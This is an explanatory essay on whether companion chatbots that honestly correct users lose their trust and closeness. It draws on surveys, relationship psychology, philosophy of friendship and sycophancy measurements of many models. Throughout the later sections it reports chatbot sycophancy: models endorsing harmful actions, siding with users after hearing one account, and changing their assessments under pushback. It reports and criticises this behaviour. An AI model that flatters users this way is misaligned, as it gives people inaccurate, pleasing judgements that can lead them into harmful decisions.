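# Whether Honest Correction by a Companion AI Erodes Trust and Closeness

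## What does it mean to say that correction erodes trust?

A companion AI is a chatbot that a person regularly treats as a confidant. Some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for this purpose, but people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and many researchers would like them to tell users when a belief is false or a plan is unwise. The usual worry is that users would then trust the chatbot less, feel less close to it, or stop using it.

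Suppose a woman who has confided in a chatbot for months tells it that she is going to cut off her sister, who missed her birthday. She mentions no earlier quarrel. Here are four replies she might get.

| Reply | Wording | Position on the plan | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "You're right to do this. Someone who forgets your birthday has shown you how little you matter to her." | Backs it | Warm |
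| Neutral | "Some people in your position cut contact, and others wait to hear the other side. Both choices have costs." | Takes none | Even |
| Blunt correction | "Don't do this. One missed birthday is poor evidence that she doesn't care, and you'd lose a sister over it." | Opposes it, with reasons | Cold |
| Warm correction | "It hurts when your own sister forgets you. I still wouldn't do this. One missed birthday is poor evidence that she doesn't care, and you'd lose a sister over it." | Opposes it, with the same reasons | Warm |

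The blunt and warm corrections have the same substance and differ only in tone. The flattering reply and the warm correction both respond to the hurt, but only the correction disagrees with the plan. If the woman likes her chatbot less after the blunt reply, she may be reacting to the disagreement or to the coldness, and nobody can tell which without also trying the warm correction.

### Who confides in what

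In practice, companions and assistants are not clearly separate. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of US adult internet users had significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, all of them general assistants. A third of that group considered the bot a friend. In South Korea, the journalist Kim Da-woon reported in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* (2026) on a recruitment platform's survey of 1,110 young job seekers. Of these, 70% had confided a worry or a private feeling to generative AI. Asked whom they turn to first with a problem, 26% named AI, behind friends (31%) but ahead of family (18%). The survey covered job seekers on one platform, so it is not a national sample.

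People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are a poor guide to how they see their relationship with it. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented personas. Only 11.8% picked companionship as their main use, but 51.0% used terms like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Some of these descriptions surely come from role-play, where "boyfriend" is a part in a story.

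*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of the two kinds of product. It surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, and interviewed fifteen from each group. Survey participants ranked sixteen roles the chatbot might play, with 16 as the top score. "Assistant" came first for ChatGPT users (an average of 14.2) and "friend" for Replika users (13.0). But "advisor" ranked high for both groups, and Replika users gave "assistant" and "partner" the same average score, 10.0.

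In the interviews, too, people used each kind of chatbot for the other's purpose. Nearly all the Replika users came mainly for companionship, but about half also used it for practical things like writing help or language practice. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. Thirteen of the fifteen ChatGPT users saw it mainly as a productivity tool, but about a third of the group also confided in it, often after some upheaval. One man first asked it medical questions about his son's chronic illness and came to rely on it for emotional support. Everyone in the study used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, and Manoli and colleagues recruited partly from online fan groups, so the proportions are weak evidence about ordinary users. The study does establish that a product's label does not determine how people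 relate to it, so companion AI has to be defined by use.

### Sycophancy and correction

In people, sycophancy involves a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) gathered dictionary definitions, most of which describe insincere praise of the powerful in the hope of some advantage. Researchers who study chatbots leave out the motive and define sycophancy by the output, as agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts warrant.

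Early work measured sycophancy on claims with a checkable answer, such as whether Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) names a broader form, social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user literally said. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what was right for you", it has both contradicted and flattered them.

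Definitions of sycophancy differ on whether a neutral reply counts. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a paper on measuring social sycophancy, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the value people derive from their self-image. It counts any excessive protection of face as sycophancy, including being indirect or avoiding conflict to protect it. By that definition, a chatbot might well be sycophantic if it offers a balanced survey of options to someone about to cut off her sister over a birthday. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, use the word only for active affirmation, which they compare with the replies of an impartial chatbot. The narrower definition works better for questions about correction because it treats neutral replies as a midpoint between backing a user and challenging one.

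Correction means telling a user that a belief is false or a plan is unwise, and giving reasons. The sister case contains both a belief (a missed birthday shows the sister doesn't care) and a plan. No one can look up whether either is right, and the chatbot has heard only one side. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when a model agrees, after hearing one account, that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Verdicts against the user need the same caution, because disagreeing by default is no more honest than agreeing by default. If the sister has ignored the woman for ten years and the birthday was only the latest example, both corrections in the table are bad advice and the reply that backs her is justified.

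### How questionnaires measure the bond

There are at least two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that someone is competent and reliable, and affective trust is the feeling that someone cares about you, along with the bond that accompanies it. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) presents a questionnaire that asks people to rate an AI agent between 27 pairs of opposed adjectives. Eighteen pairs measure cognitive trust, including unreliable–reliable, incompetent–competent and dishonest–honest. Nine measure affective trust, including apathetic–empathetic, ignoring–caring and judgemental–open-minded. Because honesty counts towards cognitive trust, an AI that corrects people bluntly could in principle gain cognitive trust while losing affective trust. However, the two scores correlated at 0.78 when Shang and colleagues developed the questionnaire,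 so agents rated higher on one tended to be rated higher on the other.

Affective and cognitive trust can still differ, as the survey by Manoli and colleagues shows. Replika users averaged 5.74 on affective trust, which included willingness to admit one's worst mistakes to the chatbot, while ChatGPT users averaged 4.03. On cognitive trust, which included taking the chatbot's advice about school and work, the averages were 4.56 and 4.49, a difference easily explained by chance. People chose their own chatbot, so the survey doesn't prove that Replika causes the warmer feeling. But evidently one chatbot can have more of its users' affection than another without being seen as more competent.

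Many studies use one general trust score, and what that score reflects depends on the setting. When Shang and colleagues used scenarios about medical diagnosis, self-driving taxis, tutoring and fitness training, cognitive trust predicted general trust far more strongly than affective trust did (coefficients of 0.88 and 0.25). When participants instead judged a chatbot's answers to someone who felt lonely, the two predicted general trust almost equally (0.55 and 0.49), though with only 44 raters. Confiding in a companion AI is closer to the second setting. Cheng and colleagues instead divided trust into performance trust (dependable, capable, consistent, meticulous) and moral trust, whose six items include both "truthful" and "considerate". A correction that raised one of those two ratings and lowered the other could leave the moral trust score unchanged.

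Closeness is the sense that another person, or chatbot, is part of one's life. The standard measure is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, a row of pictures in which two circles, "self" and "other", overlap by increasing amounts. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, had participants choose the picture that fit them and the AI. Other researchers measure feeling understood, the sense that the other party grasps and accepts you, which psychologists treat as a main source of closeness. Ibrahim and colleagues measured feeling understood for the chatbot and used the circles only for participants' human confidants, so their chatbot results concern a source of closeness more than closeness itself.

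Willingness to return is the simplest to ask about. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use the model for similar questions in future. In one of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had people try three chatbots and pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Both measures record intentions that people formed minutes after a short conversation with a chatbot they had no history with. Returning is also a weak measure of trust, because someone may go back to a flatterer for comfort without believing the flattery, or stay away from a candid advisor because the advice resolved the problem.

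### When a fall in trust is a loss

Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable and well-disposed the trusted party is, and only a loss of warranted trust counts against correction. Suppose a user would act on eight out of ten pieces of a chatbot's advice, but only five of the ten are sound. After a correction she becomes warier and would act on six. Her trust has fallen, but it now matches the chatbot's reliability more closely. If eight of the ten had been sound, the same fall would have led her to pass up two good pieces of advice. By the same reasoning, a rise in trust after flattery can be harmful.

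Participants' own ratings cannot show whether their trust is warranted. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to the flattering model described it with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving one. If people mistake flattery for an honest assessment, a high trust score may reflect that mistake. A study also has to check whether the advice was good, which is hard to do in personal matters.

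Affective trust raises a further difficulty because it is a feeling that someone cares, and people disagree about whether a chatbot cares about anything. Many of the Replika users Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to the chatbot but hesitated to credit it with "real" human qualities. A workable standard is whether the chatbot's replies serve the user's interests, regardless of whether it has an inner life. By that standard, the flattering reply to the woman with the sister deserves less affective trust than the warm correction, even if it feels kinder when she reads it.

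### Three claims, and what to compare correction with

"Correction erodes trust" can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of test.

1. Correction lowers trust at once. To test this, researchers assign people at random to a chatbot that corrects them or one that does not, and measure trust straight after the conversation.
2. Correction slows the growth of closeness. This takes repeated conversations and repeated measurement, because the claim is about the slope and a single reading gives only the level.
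3. Correction ends relationships that already exist. Here the participants must be people with a companion of their own, and the outcome is whether they leave it, replace it or stop confiding in it.

None of these implies the others. Trust might dip after a correction and recover within the week. Closeness might grow more slowly for years without anyone leaving. Research on human teams reviewed by Shang and colleagues suggests that affective trust withstands short-term errors better than cognitive trust does, so an established bond might survive a correction that would put off a new user. But leaving a chatbot is easy. One Replika user told Manoli and colleagues that her companion had said it wanted a week or two away from her. She was heartbroken, pleaded with it, and then erased the conversation from its memory. A user who can delete a quarrel has less need to end the relationship over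 it, and also less need to take in what the chatbot said. Interviews with current users are biased on the third claim, too, because they miss the people whom a correction drove away.

Whether correction erodes trust also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people rate their trust in a flattering chatbot at 5.5 out of 7 and in a correcting one at 5.0. Flattery may have raised trust, correction may have lowered it, or both, and finding out requires a neutral chatbot for comparison. Correction has lowered trust by the full half point if the neutral chatbot scores 5.5, and not at all if it scores 5.0.

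Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment had no such midpoint. They instructed the flattering version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second instruction makes the model condemn whatever the user did, which is harsher than correction as defined above. In the version of the paper published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Their experiment therefore comes close to comparing ordinary chatbots with a disapproving one.

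Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral midpoint between affirming and challenging the user. Models tend to affirm by default, so the researchers had one model write a reply without instructions on what stance to take, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. For the challenging chatbot, they started from the neutral instructions and added a hidden exchange asking the model to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. All versions had the same instructions on tone, so the intended difference was in substance.

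The right comparison depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to know whether correction itself reduces trust needs to compare the correcting chatbot with the neutral one. A company worried about losing users to a more agreeable rival needs to compare it with the flattering one. For the woman with the sister, the comparison is with what her own chatbot has been telling her for months. If it mostly agreed with her, even the neutral reply may feel like a rebuff.

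## What do honesty and criticism do to close relationships between people?

Experiments on chatbots that correct people are few and recent, but psychologists have studied honesty and criticism between spouses, dating partners and friends for decades. Some of their results suggest that people stay close by seeing each other generously, while others suggest that close relationships survive hard truths and sometimes need them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things: a high opinion of someone's character, a lie about a coin toss, and a complaint raised on camera.

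### Seeing a partner in the best light

Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, made the best-known case for judging a partner generously. They recruited 98 dating couples and another 82 couples, most of them married, who had been together for six and a half years on average. Both partners rated themselves and each other from 1 to 9 on 21 traits, such as patient, witty, lazy and moody. The researchers had no objective measure of these traits, so they used each person's self-rating as the benchmark. Most people flatter themselves a little, so anyone who rates a partner more favorably than the partner does is probably being generous.

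In the mostly married sample, people rated their partners 6.51 on average, while the partners rated themselves 6.24. Dating women rated their boyfriends 0.84 points higher than the men rated themselves, but dating men rated their girlfriends almost exactly as the women rated themselves. People were happier in the relationship if they idealised their partner (standardised coefficients of 0.34 for the mostly married sample and 0.53 for the dating sample). They were also happier if their partner idealised them, though this link was weaker (0.20 and 0.24). Being idealised is the closer parallel to confiding in a companion AI, because the user receives the good opinion.

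Everyone filled in the questionnaires only once, so happiness may have produced the generous ratings. *Positive illusions in marital relationships* is stronger on timing because it followed 168 newlywed couples for 13 years. It also used a stronger benchmark, measuring idealisation by how much more agreeable people thought their spouse was than the spouse's day-to-day behaviour would predict. Couples who idealised each other as newlyweds were less likely to fall out of love later. This makes the simplest version of reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't settle the matter, because couples who start out happier may both idealise each other more and stay in love longer.

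The psychologist William Swann has argued nearly the opposite. His theory of self-verification holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because being known makes life predictable. Swann, Hixon and De La Ronde (1992) found that married people were more committed to spouses who shared their view of themselves, even when that view was low. Murray and colleagues found almost no sign of this pattern in their own data. Married people were happier when their spouse saw the best in them, whether or not they saw themselves that way. But the study is a weak test of Swann's claim about people with low opinions of themselves, because its participants' self-esteem averaged about 3.4 on a four-point scale, so few of them can have had a really low opinion of themselves.

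In Swann's laboratory experiments, people with negative self-views who had to choose quickly between two evaluators picked the one who thought well of them. They did the same when they had to keep a phone number in mind while choosing. They preferred the evaluator who shared their low opinion of themselves only when they had time to think. A rating given seconds after a chatbot's reply may therefore favour praise more than a considered judgement would, at least among people who think badly of themselves.

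Lackenbauer and colleagues point out that people seem to want both accuracy and a favourable bias from a partner. The two are statistically independent, so a partner can offer both. Suppose a man gives himself 7 for wit, 6 for patience and 4 for tidiness, and his wife gives him 8, 7 and 5. She overrates him on everything, yet she knows where his strengths and weaknesses lie. She could tell him to pick up his clothes without thinking any less of him. The research on positive illusions supports thinking well of a person, which is different from agreeing with whatever the person believes or plans to do.

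### Well-meant lies and two kinds of trust

Levine and Schweitzer (2015) challenge honesty more directly in *Prosocial lies*, using a series of experiments with small sums of money. They distinguish two kinds of trust. Benevolence-based trust is a willingness to make yourself vulnerable to someone because you think they mean you well. Integrity-based trust is a willingness to rely on what someone says because you think they are truthful. The first is close to affective trust, and the second overlaps with the part of cognitive trust that concerns honesty.

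In the first experiment, with 121 people, a "sender" saw a coin land on heads and told the participant either "heads" or "tails". If the participant then guessed correctly, the sender got $2 and the participant got nothing. If the participant guessed wrong, the sender got $1.75 and the participant got $1. A lie cost the sender 25 cents and was likely to earn the participant a dollar. Participants then learned all this and played a trust game with the same sender. They could keep a dollar or pass it to the sender, in which case it tripled and the sender chose whether to return half. Of the participants who had been lied to, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those who had been told the truth.

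The honest sender in this game had taken an extra 25 cents at the participant's expense, so people may have been punishing selfishness rather than honesty. Levine and Schweitzer separated the two by adding games in which telling the truth was the generous option. In the largest version, 974 people learned either how a sender had treated someone else or nothing about the sender's choice, then decided whether to pass their money.

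| What the participant knew about the sender | Share who passed the money |
|---|---|
| Lied, to the other person's benefit | 71% |
| Told the truth, to the other person's benefit | 66% |
| Choice not revealed (two versions of the game) | 44% and 49% |
| Told the truth, for selfish gain | 28% |
| Lied, for selfish gain | 22% |

Motive made a large difference, but within each motive Levine and Schweitzer found no statistically significant difference between lying and telling the truth. A correction offered for someone's own good belongs in the second row, where it earns about as much benevolence-based trust as a kind lie. However, participants saw the payoffs, so they knew the motive. Someone whose friend objects to a plan has to guess whether the friend is being helpful, envious or irritable.

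The last experiment tested integrity-based trust. Its 457 participants learned that another player had faced four coin tosses and had either lied every time to the partner's benefit or told the truth every time at the partner's expense. Some participants then played the trust game, and again more of them trusted the liar (57%) than the truth-teller (40%). Others played a game in which the same player reported whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money. The player stood to gain if participants believed a false report, and participants could either rely on the report or give up some of their winnings to check it. In this game, 37% relied on the liar and 57% on the truth-teller.

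In a pilot of the jar game, 31% of people relied on a report from a player they knew nothing about, which was not significantly different from the 37% who relied on the kind liar. So people trusted the liars no less than a stranger, but the liars did not gain the extra trust that a record of honesty earns.

Every participant in these games knew about the lie, but outside the laboratory people often don't know when they have been lied to. *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society* (Le and Chopik, 2025), a review of research on honesty, notes that people are poor at detecting lies and that friends show little agreement about which of them is honest. A flatterer who is never found out can keep both kinds of trust, even though the trust in his word is unwarranted. The people who called Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot "objective" may well have misplaced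 their trust in this way.

Levine, explaining the work for her business school, Chicago Booth, describes when people think a kind lie does some good. If a colleague has given a poor presentation and can't act on the criticism, most people would say that a lie spares pointless pain. If the colleague could still improve it, the truth is useful. The woman who plans to cut off her sister has not done it yet, so the truth can still help her.

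### Is honesty as painful as people expect?

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, asked people to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. They randomly assigned others to be kind, or just to pay attention to how they communicated, and asked a separate group to imagine following the same instructions. Being honest was more pleasant, made participants feel more connected to others, and did less harm to their relationships than the separate group had predicted. In laboratory experiments, people who were close to each other discussed difficult personal questions or gave each other negative feedback, and honesty again went better than predicted.

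This is good evidence that people are too afraid of honesty, but it doesn't show that honesty works better than tact. Levine and Cohen mainly compare people's experience of being honest with their forecasts, and an experience can be better than expected but still unpleasant. People who are told to be honest also still choose their words, and presumably few of them were insulting during the three days.

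*Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate* (Le, Chee and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder kind of honesty in 214 couples who had been together for 15 years on average. Each person privately described two things they wanted their partner to change. The researchers picked the one the person was least comfortable raising but still willing to discuss, and the couple talked about it on camera in the laboratory for six minutes. Observers compared what people had written in private with what they said. The partners also rated how honest the speaker had been, from 1 to 7.

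Both partners felt worse after these conversations than after an earlier chat about their day, and the partner hearing the request felt worse than the one making it. But the more honest the listener thought the speaker had been, the more satisfied the listener was with the relationship immediately afterwards (roughly three quarters of a point for each point of perceived honesty) and the more motivated to change. The observers' ratings didn't predict how satisfied listeners said they were on the day, but each extra point predicted higher satisfaction three months later, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the other long-term outcomes showed no effect.

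The study did not assign people to be honest or evasive, so honest couples may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure, although most of the results held after adjusting for how happy the couples had been beforehand. The study is also limited because nearly everyone was honest (speakers rated themselves 6.58 out of 7 on average) and hardly anyone was harsh. Le and colleagues found no consistent sign that a speaker's bluntness or kindness changed the benefit of honesty, but observers rated average bluntness at only 1.74 out of 5, so we can't learn much about rudeness from this sample.

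These benefits did not depend on whether the listener's impression of honesty was accurate. A chatbot that sounds candid while agreeing with everything might produce the same benefits.

### Asking someone to change

In *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships*, Overall and colleagues (2009) found that being satisfied with a relationship and acting on criticism did not always go together. They filmed 61 couples as each partner tried to get the other to change something, then asked for ratings of actual change every three months for a year. They classified each partner's behaviour as positive or negative and as direct or indirect. Explaining the problem and proposing a solution is positive and direct, while demanding and blaming is negative and direct. Softening the issue with affection or humour is positive and indirect.

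Overall and colleagues found that straight after the discussion, couples thought the direct approaches, even the positive ones, had gone relatively badly and the soft, indirect approach had gone well. But over the following year, partners who had received direct approaches reported more change, while the soft approach predicted none.

The delayed benefit was change in the thing complained about, which is not the same as closeness, so it does not show that couples should criticise each other more. People can also take criticism as a judgement of the whole relationship. Overall and Fletcher (2010) surveyed 202 people, 155 of whom they followed for six months, and found that those who felt their partner was trying to change them inferred that they fell short of what the partner wanted. *Improving intimate relationships* (Hira and Overall, 2011), a study of 160 people, found that those who tried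 to improve their relationship by changing their partner used harsher methods, had less success and rated the relationship worse. People with disappointing partners presumably try harder to change them, so some of this association is probably due to unhappiness causing criticism.

A review by Overall and McNulty (2017), *What Type of Communication during Conflict is Beneficial for Intimate Relationships?*, reconciles much of this. Direct opposition tends to help when the problem is serious and the partner is able to change, and to hurt when the partner is too insecure to respond well. Affection and validation help with problems that are minor or can't be fixed, but they can do harm when a serious problem needs fixing, because they reduce the pressure to change. Overall told the NZ Herald that conflict does good only if the negativity matches the seriousness of the problem, and that a towel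 on the floor doesn't justify an explosion. Le and Chopik give similar examples of needlessly harmful truths, such as telling people that you dislike their gift or their cooking.

By these standards the sister case is a good candidate for correction, because the stakes are high and the woman can still change her mind. But we can't predict from the research whether she will be secure enough that evening to hear it.

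### Feeling understood by someone who disagrees

A 2004 theory by the psychologists Harry Reis, Margaret Clark and John Holmes helps to explain these results. They proposed that people feel close because of perceived partner responsiveness, the belief that the other person attends to, and reacts supportively to, the things that are central to who you are. This belief has three parts: that the other person understands you, values you (they call this "validation") and cares about your welfare. Feeling understood, as chatbot researchers use the term, covers the first part and some of the second.

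None of the three parts requires agreement. The warm correction to the woman with the sister shows understanding of her hurt and care about what she could lose. "Validation" can be confusing because people use the word both for respecting a person and for endorsing what the person thinks. Flattery conflates the two. A friend can take the woman's pain seriously and still think her plan is a mistake.

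Research on couples' conflicts has found that fights lower people's satisfaction with a relationship less when they feel understood during them, even after accounting for how important the issue was and how pleasant the conversation was. Couples did not need to settle the dispute to get this benefit. The result also fits the explanation Murray and colleagues thought likely for their own findings, that people felt accepted despite their faults. A person can only feel accepted despite a fault if both people know about it.

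People can feel understood by someone who disagrees with them, but only up to a point. Responsiveness concerns what is central to the self, so correcting a belief that someone has built their life around is harder than correcting them about the date of a train. Overall and Fletcher's participants took their partners' efforts to change them as a judgment of themselves, which shows how readily people go from hearing "this should change" to hearing "you aren't good enough". Wording presumably affects how often this happens, which is why teachers who set high standards tell students they can meet them, and why therapists stop to repair a rupture with a client.

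### The flatterer and the loyal friend

Philosophers wrote about the same conflict long before psychologists did. In *On Friendship* (44 BC), Cicero quotes the playwright Terence's line that compliance wins friends and truth wins hatred. He accepts that truth can cause trouble but thinks compliance causes more, because it indulges a friend's faults and lets him rush to ruin. He thinks friends should both give and accept criticism. About 150 years later, in *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, Plutarch describes the flatterer as a false friend who copies a real friend's pleasantness. He says he has no use for a friend who nods whenever he nods, since his own shadow does that better. He suggests that one way to detect a flatterer is to change your opinion and see whether the other person changes his.

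Plutarch also noticed that clever flatterers imitate candour. They scold people for trifles, such as untidy clothes, and keep quiet about serious faults. Le and colleagues found that perceived honesty brings benefits whether or not the perception is accurate, which suggests why such imitation might work.

Two modern philosophers have argued that good friends owe each other less than impartial truth, and that friendship can conflict with the ordinary rules for forming beliefs. Simon Keller, in *Friendship and Belief* (2004), imagines someone whose friend is about to read her poetry in public, at a place where the poetry is usually poor. He would expect little from a stranger, but Keller thinks that a good friend will be disposed to expect better of her and to hear the poems more favourably, even without evidence that they are good. Sarah Stroud, in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006),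 argues that a good friend who hears that the other has behaved badly looks harder for holes in the story and for innocent explanations, and ends up believing something kinder than a neutral listener would.

Jason Kawall replied to Stroud and Keller in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013). He denies that friendship demands biased beliefs, and argues that any slight bias it permits is within the bounds of reasonable belief. This seems right about many of Stroud's cases. Someone who has known a friend for twenty years has a lot of evidence about her character, so it is rational to doubt a nasty story that doesn't fit. Keller's case is harder to explain this way, because knowing that a friend is kind and clever is not evidence that she can write poems.

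Even if Keller and Stroud are right, their arguments give little support to sycophancy. They concern what a friend believes about your character and abilities, and it doesn't follow that the friend should endorse your plans. A friend who is convinced that the woman is a good person can still think she is wrong to cut off her sister, and has more reason than a stranger to tell her so. Partiality also harms people outside the friendship. A confidant who always believes the woman's side will decide against the sister without hearing from her.

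### What may not carry over to a chatbot

All of this evidence comes from people who had a stake in each other or, in the coin games, could at least gain or lose money. A companion AI differs in at least three ways.

Someone who tells a friend an unwelcome truth may lose the friend, and both of them know it. That makes candour a sign of care, since an indifferent person would have kept quiet. A chatbot has no friendship to lose. Its developer could lose a customer, but users are unlikely to see that risk as a sign of care. Correction from a chatbot might still be easier to take, because a chatbot has no envy or grudges, and in Levine and Schweitzer's games suspicion of selfish motives damaged trust more than lying did. How users interpret a chatbot's motives is therefore an empirical question. Le and Chopik cite research suggesting that people rely on conversational agents as though they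 were well-meaning human partners. If so, users might give a candid chatbot some of the credit they would give a candid friend.

The second is history. The couples in the studies by Murray, Le and their colleagues had mostly been together for years, and could weigh one criticism against all the help and affection they had received. A chatbot may store months of conversations, but they contain only what the user chose to tell it. It was not at the earlier birthdays and has never met the sister. When it disagrees, the woman can reasonably answer that it doesn't know her family, and unlike an old friend, it has no memories of its own to compare with her account.

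Third, the user can switch the chatbot off. In Overall and colleagues' study, the benefits of directness took months to show. Couples usually have strong reasons to stay together after a bad evening, such as a shared home, children or years of attachment. A chatbot's user can leave long before any benefit of the correction appears.

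## How often do chatbots avoid correcting people, and why?

In tests from 2025, leading models very rarely told people outright that they were wrong to do something. Newer models vary greatly, and a few hardly ever endorse a claim they should dispute. Chatbots avoid correcting people partly because training rewards replies that people like, and partly because of what the chatbot remembers about its user.

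### The survey of eleven models

For their paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human answer, usually a top-voted Reddit reply and occasionally an advice columnist's response. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 single sentences in which someone mentions doing or planning something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

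The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3, three versions of Meta's Llama, two Mistral models and one from Qwen. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

For the first and third sets, GPT-4o labeled each reply as explicitly endorsing the user's action, explicitly not endorsing it, implicitly endorsing it, or neutral or irrelevant. Human annotators could not reliably tell the last two categories apart, so Cheng and colleagues dropped both and calculated the endorsement rate from the remaining replies. In the case of the woman and her sister, the flattering reply would count as an endorsement, both corrections would count as non-endorsements, and the neutral reply would be dropped. For the forum posts, the models had to answer either "at fault" or "not at fault."

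| Messages | Human answers endorsing the action | Models endorsing it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Posts by people the forum judged wrong | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions | No human answers | 47% |

Humans endorsed users in 39% of the advice requests, while the counts in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues give an average of 87% for the models. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of 48 percentage points. The headline figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is probably the average of the three sets' gaps (48, 51 and 47 points). Read as a ratio, it would put the models at only about 58% on the advice requests.

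These rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which made up 57% to 86% of replies to advice requests, depending on the model, and 68% of the human answers. With every reply included, models explicitly endorsed the user's action 25% of the time, about twice the human rate of 12%. They explicitly declined to endorse it 3% of the time, about a sixth of the human rate of 19%. The difference in disagreement is larger, and it matters more here because this section is about how often chatbots avoid correcting people.

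The replies that took no side may also have done harm. When Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies for their experiments on users, people often took them as approval.

The human baseline probably exaggerates how candid most people are. Strangers on Reddit have no friendship to protect, and other readers reward them for being frank. One commenter in the data told a person asking for advice, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Few friends would put it like that, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend may well be smaller than the gap between a chatbot and a Reddit commenter.

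The 51% is also weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but a model choosing at random between the two verdicts would still have sided with the poster half the time. When Cheng and colleagues let the models reply freely and scored the answers as they had for the other sets, the figure rose to 56%. Someone who has behaved badly still has about an even chance of being told they haven't, which is alarming, but the cause could be poor moral judgement as much as flattery.

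On harmful actions, individual models differed widely. Qwen endorsed 22% of those on which it took a side, and DeepSeek 71%.

### Newer models and real conversations

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested fourteen more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a claim that it should dispute or qualify. The rate at which models failed to do so ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because the rates vary so widely, it makes little sense to discuss how sycophantic "AI" is without naming the model.

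Models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement (34% of the time) than when the user seemed open to it (14%). Some of the people who seemed unreceptive presumably needed correction most.

Measuring how often chatbots avoid correcting people in ordinary use requires real conversations rather than invented messages. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 for its study of personal guidance, and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier picked out about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

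Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Sometimes Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In other conversations, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

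Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, at 18% compared with 9% when they didn't. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its assessment after the user objected. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others, which Anthropic thinks helps explain why relationship advice was sycophantic so often. But this difference can't explain much. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the rate of sycophancy, six points more pushback adds only about half a point, and the rate for relationship conversations is sixteen points above the overall average. The other factor Anthropic mentions, that Claude hears only one side of the story, is probably more important.

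Anthropic evaluated its own product using another Claude model, which may share some of the flaws it was meant to detect. The gap between the 9% and the 87% from the eleven-model survey also doesn't show progress, because Anthropic counted all guidance conversations, including those where nothing called for disagreement, while Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that took a side. Anthropic's comparison of two of its own models on the same test is better evidence of progress. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company says it has also begun to monitor honesty and respect for users' autonomy in its system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models.

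### Raters prefer agreement, and models learn it

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with preference training. In the standard version, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the preference model gives those replies higher scores, and the chatbot is trained to agree more, without anyone at the company intending it.

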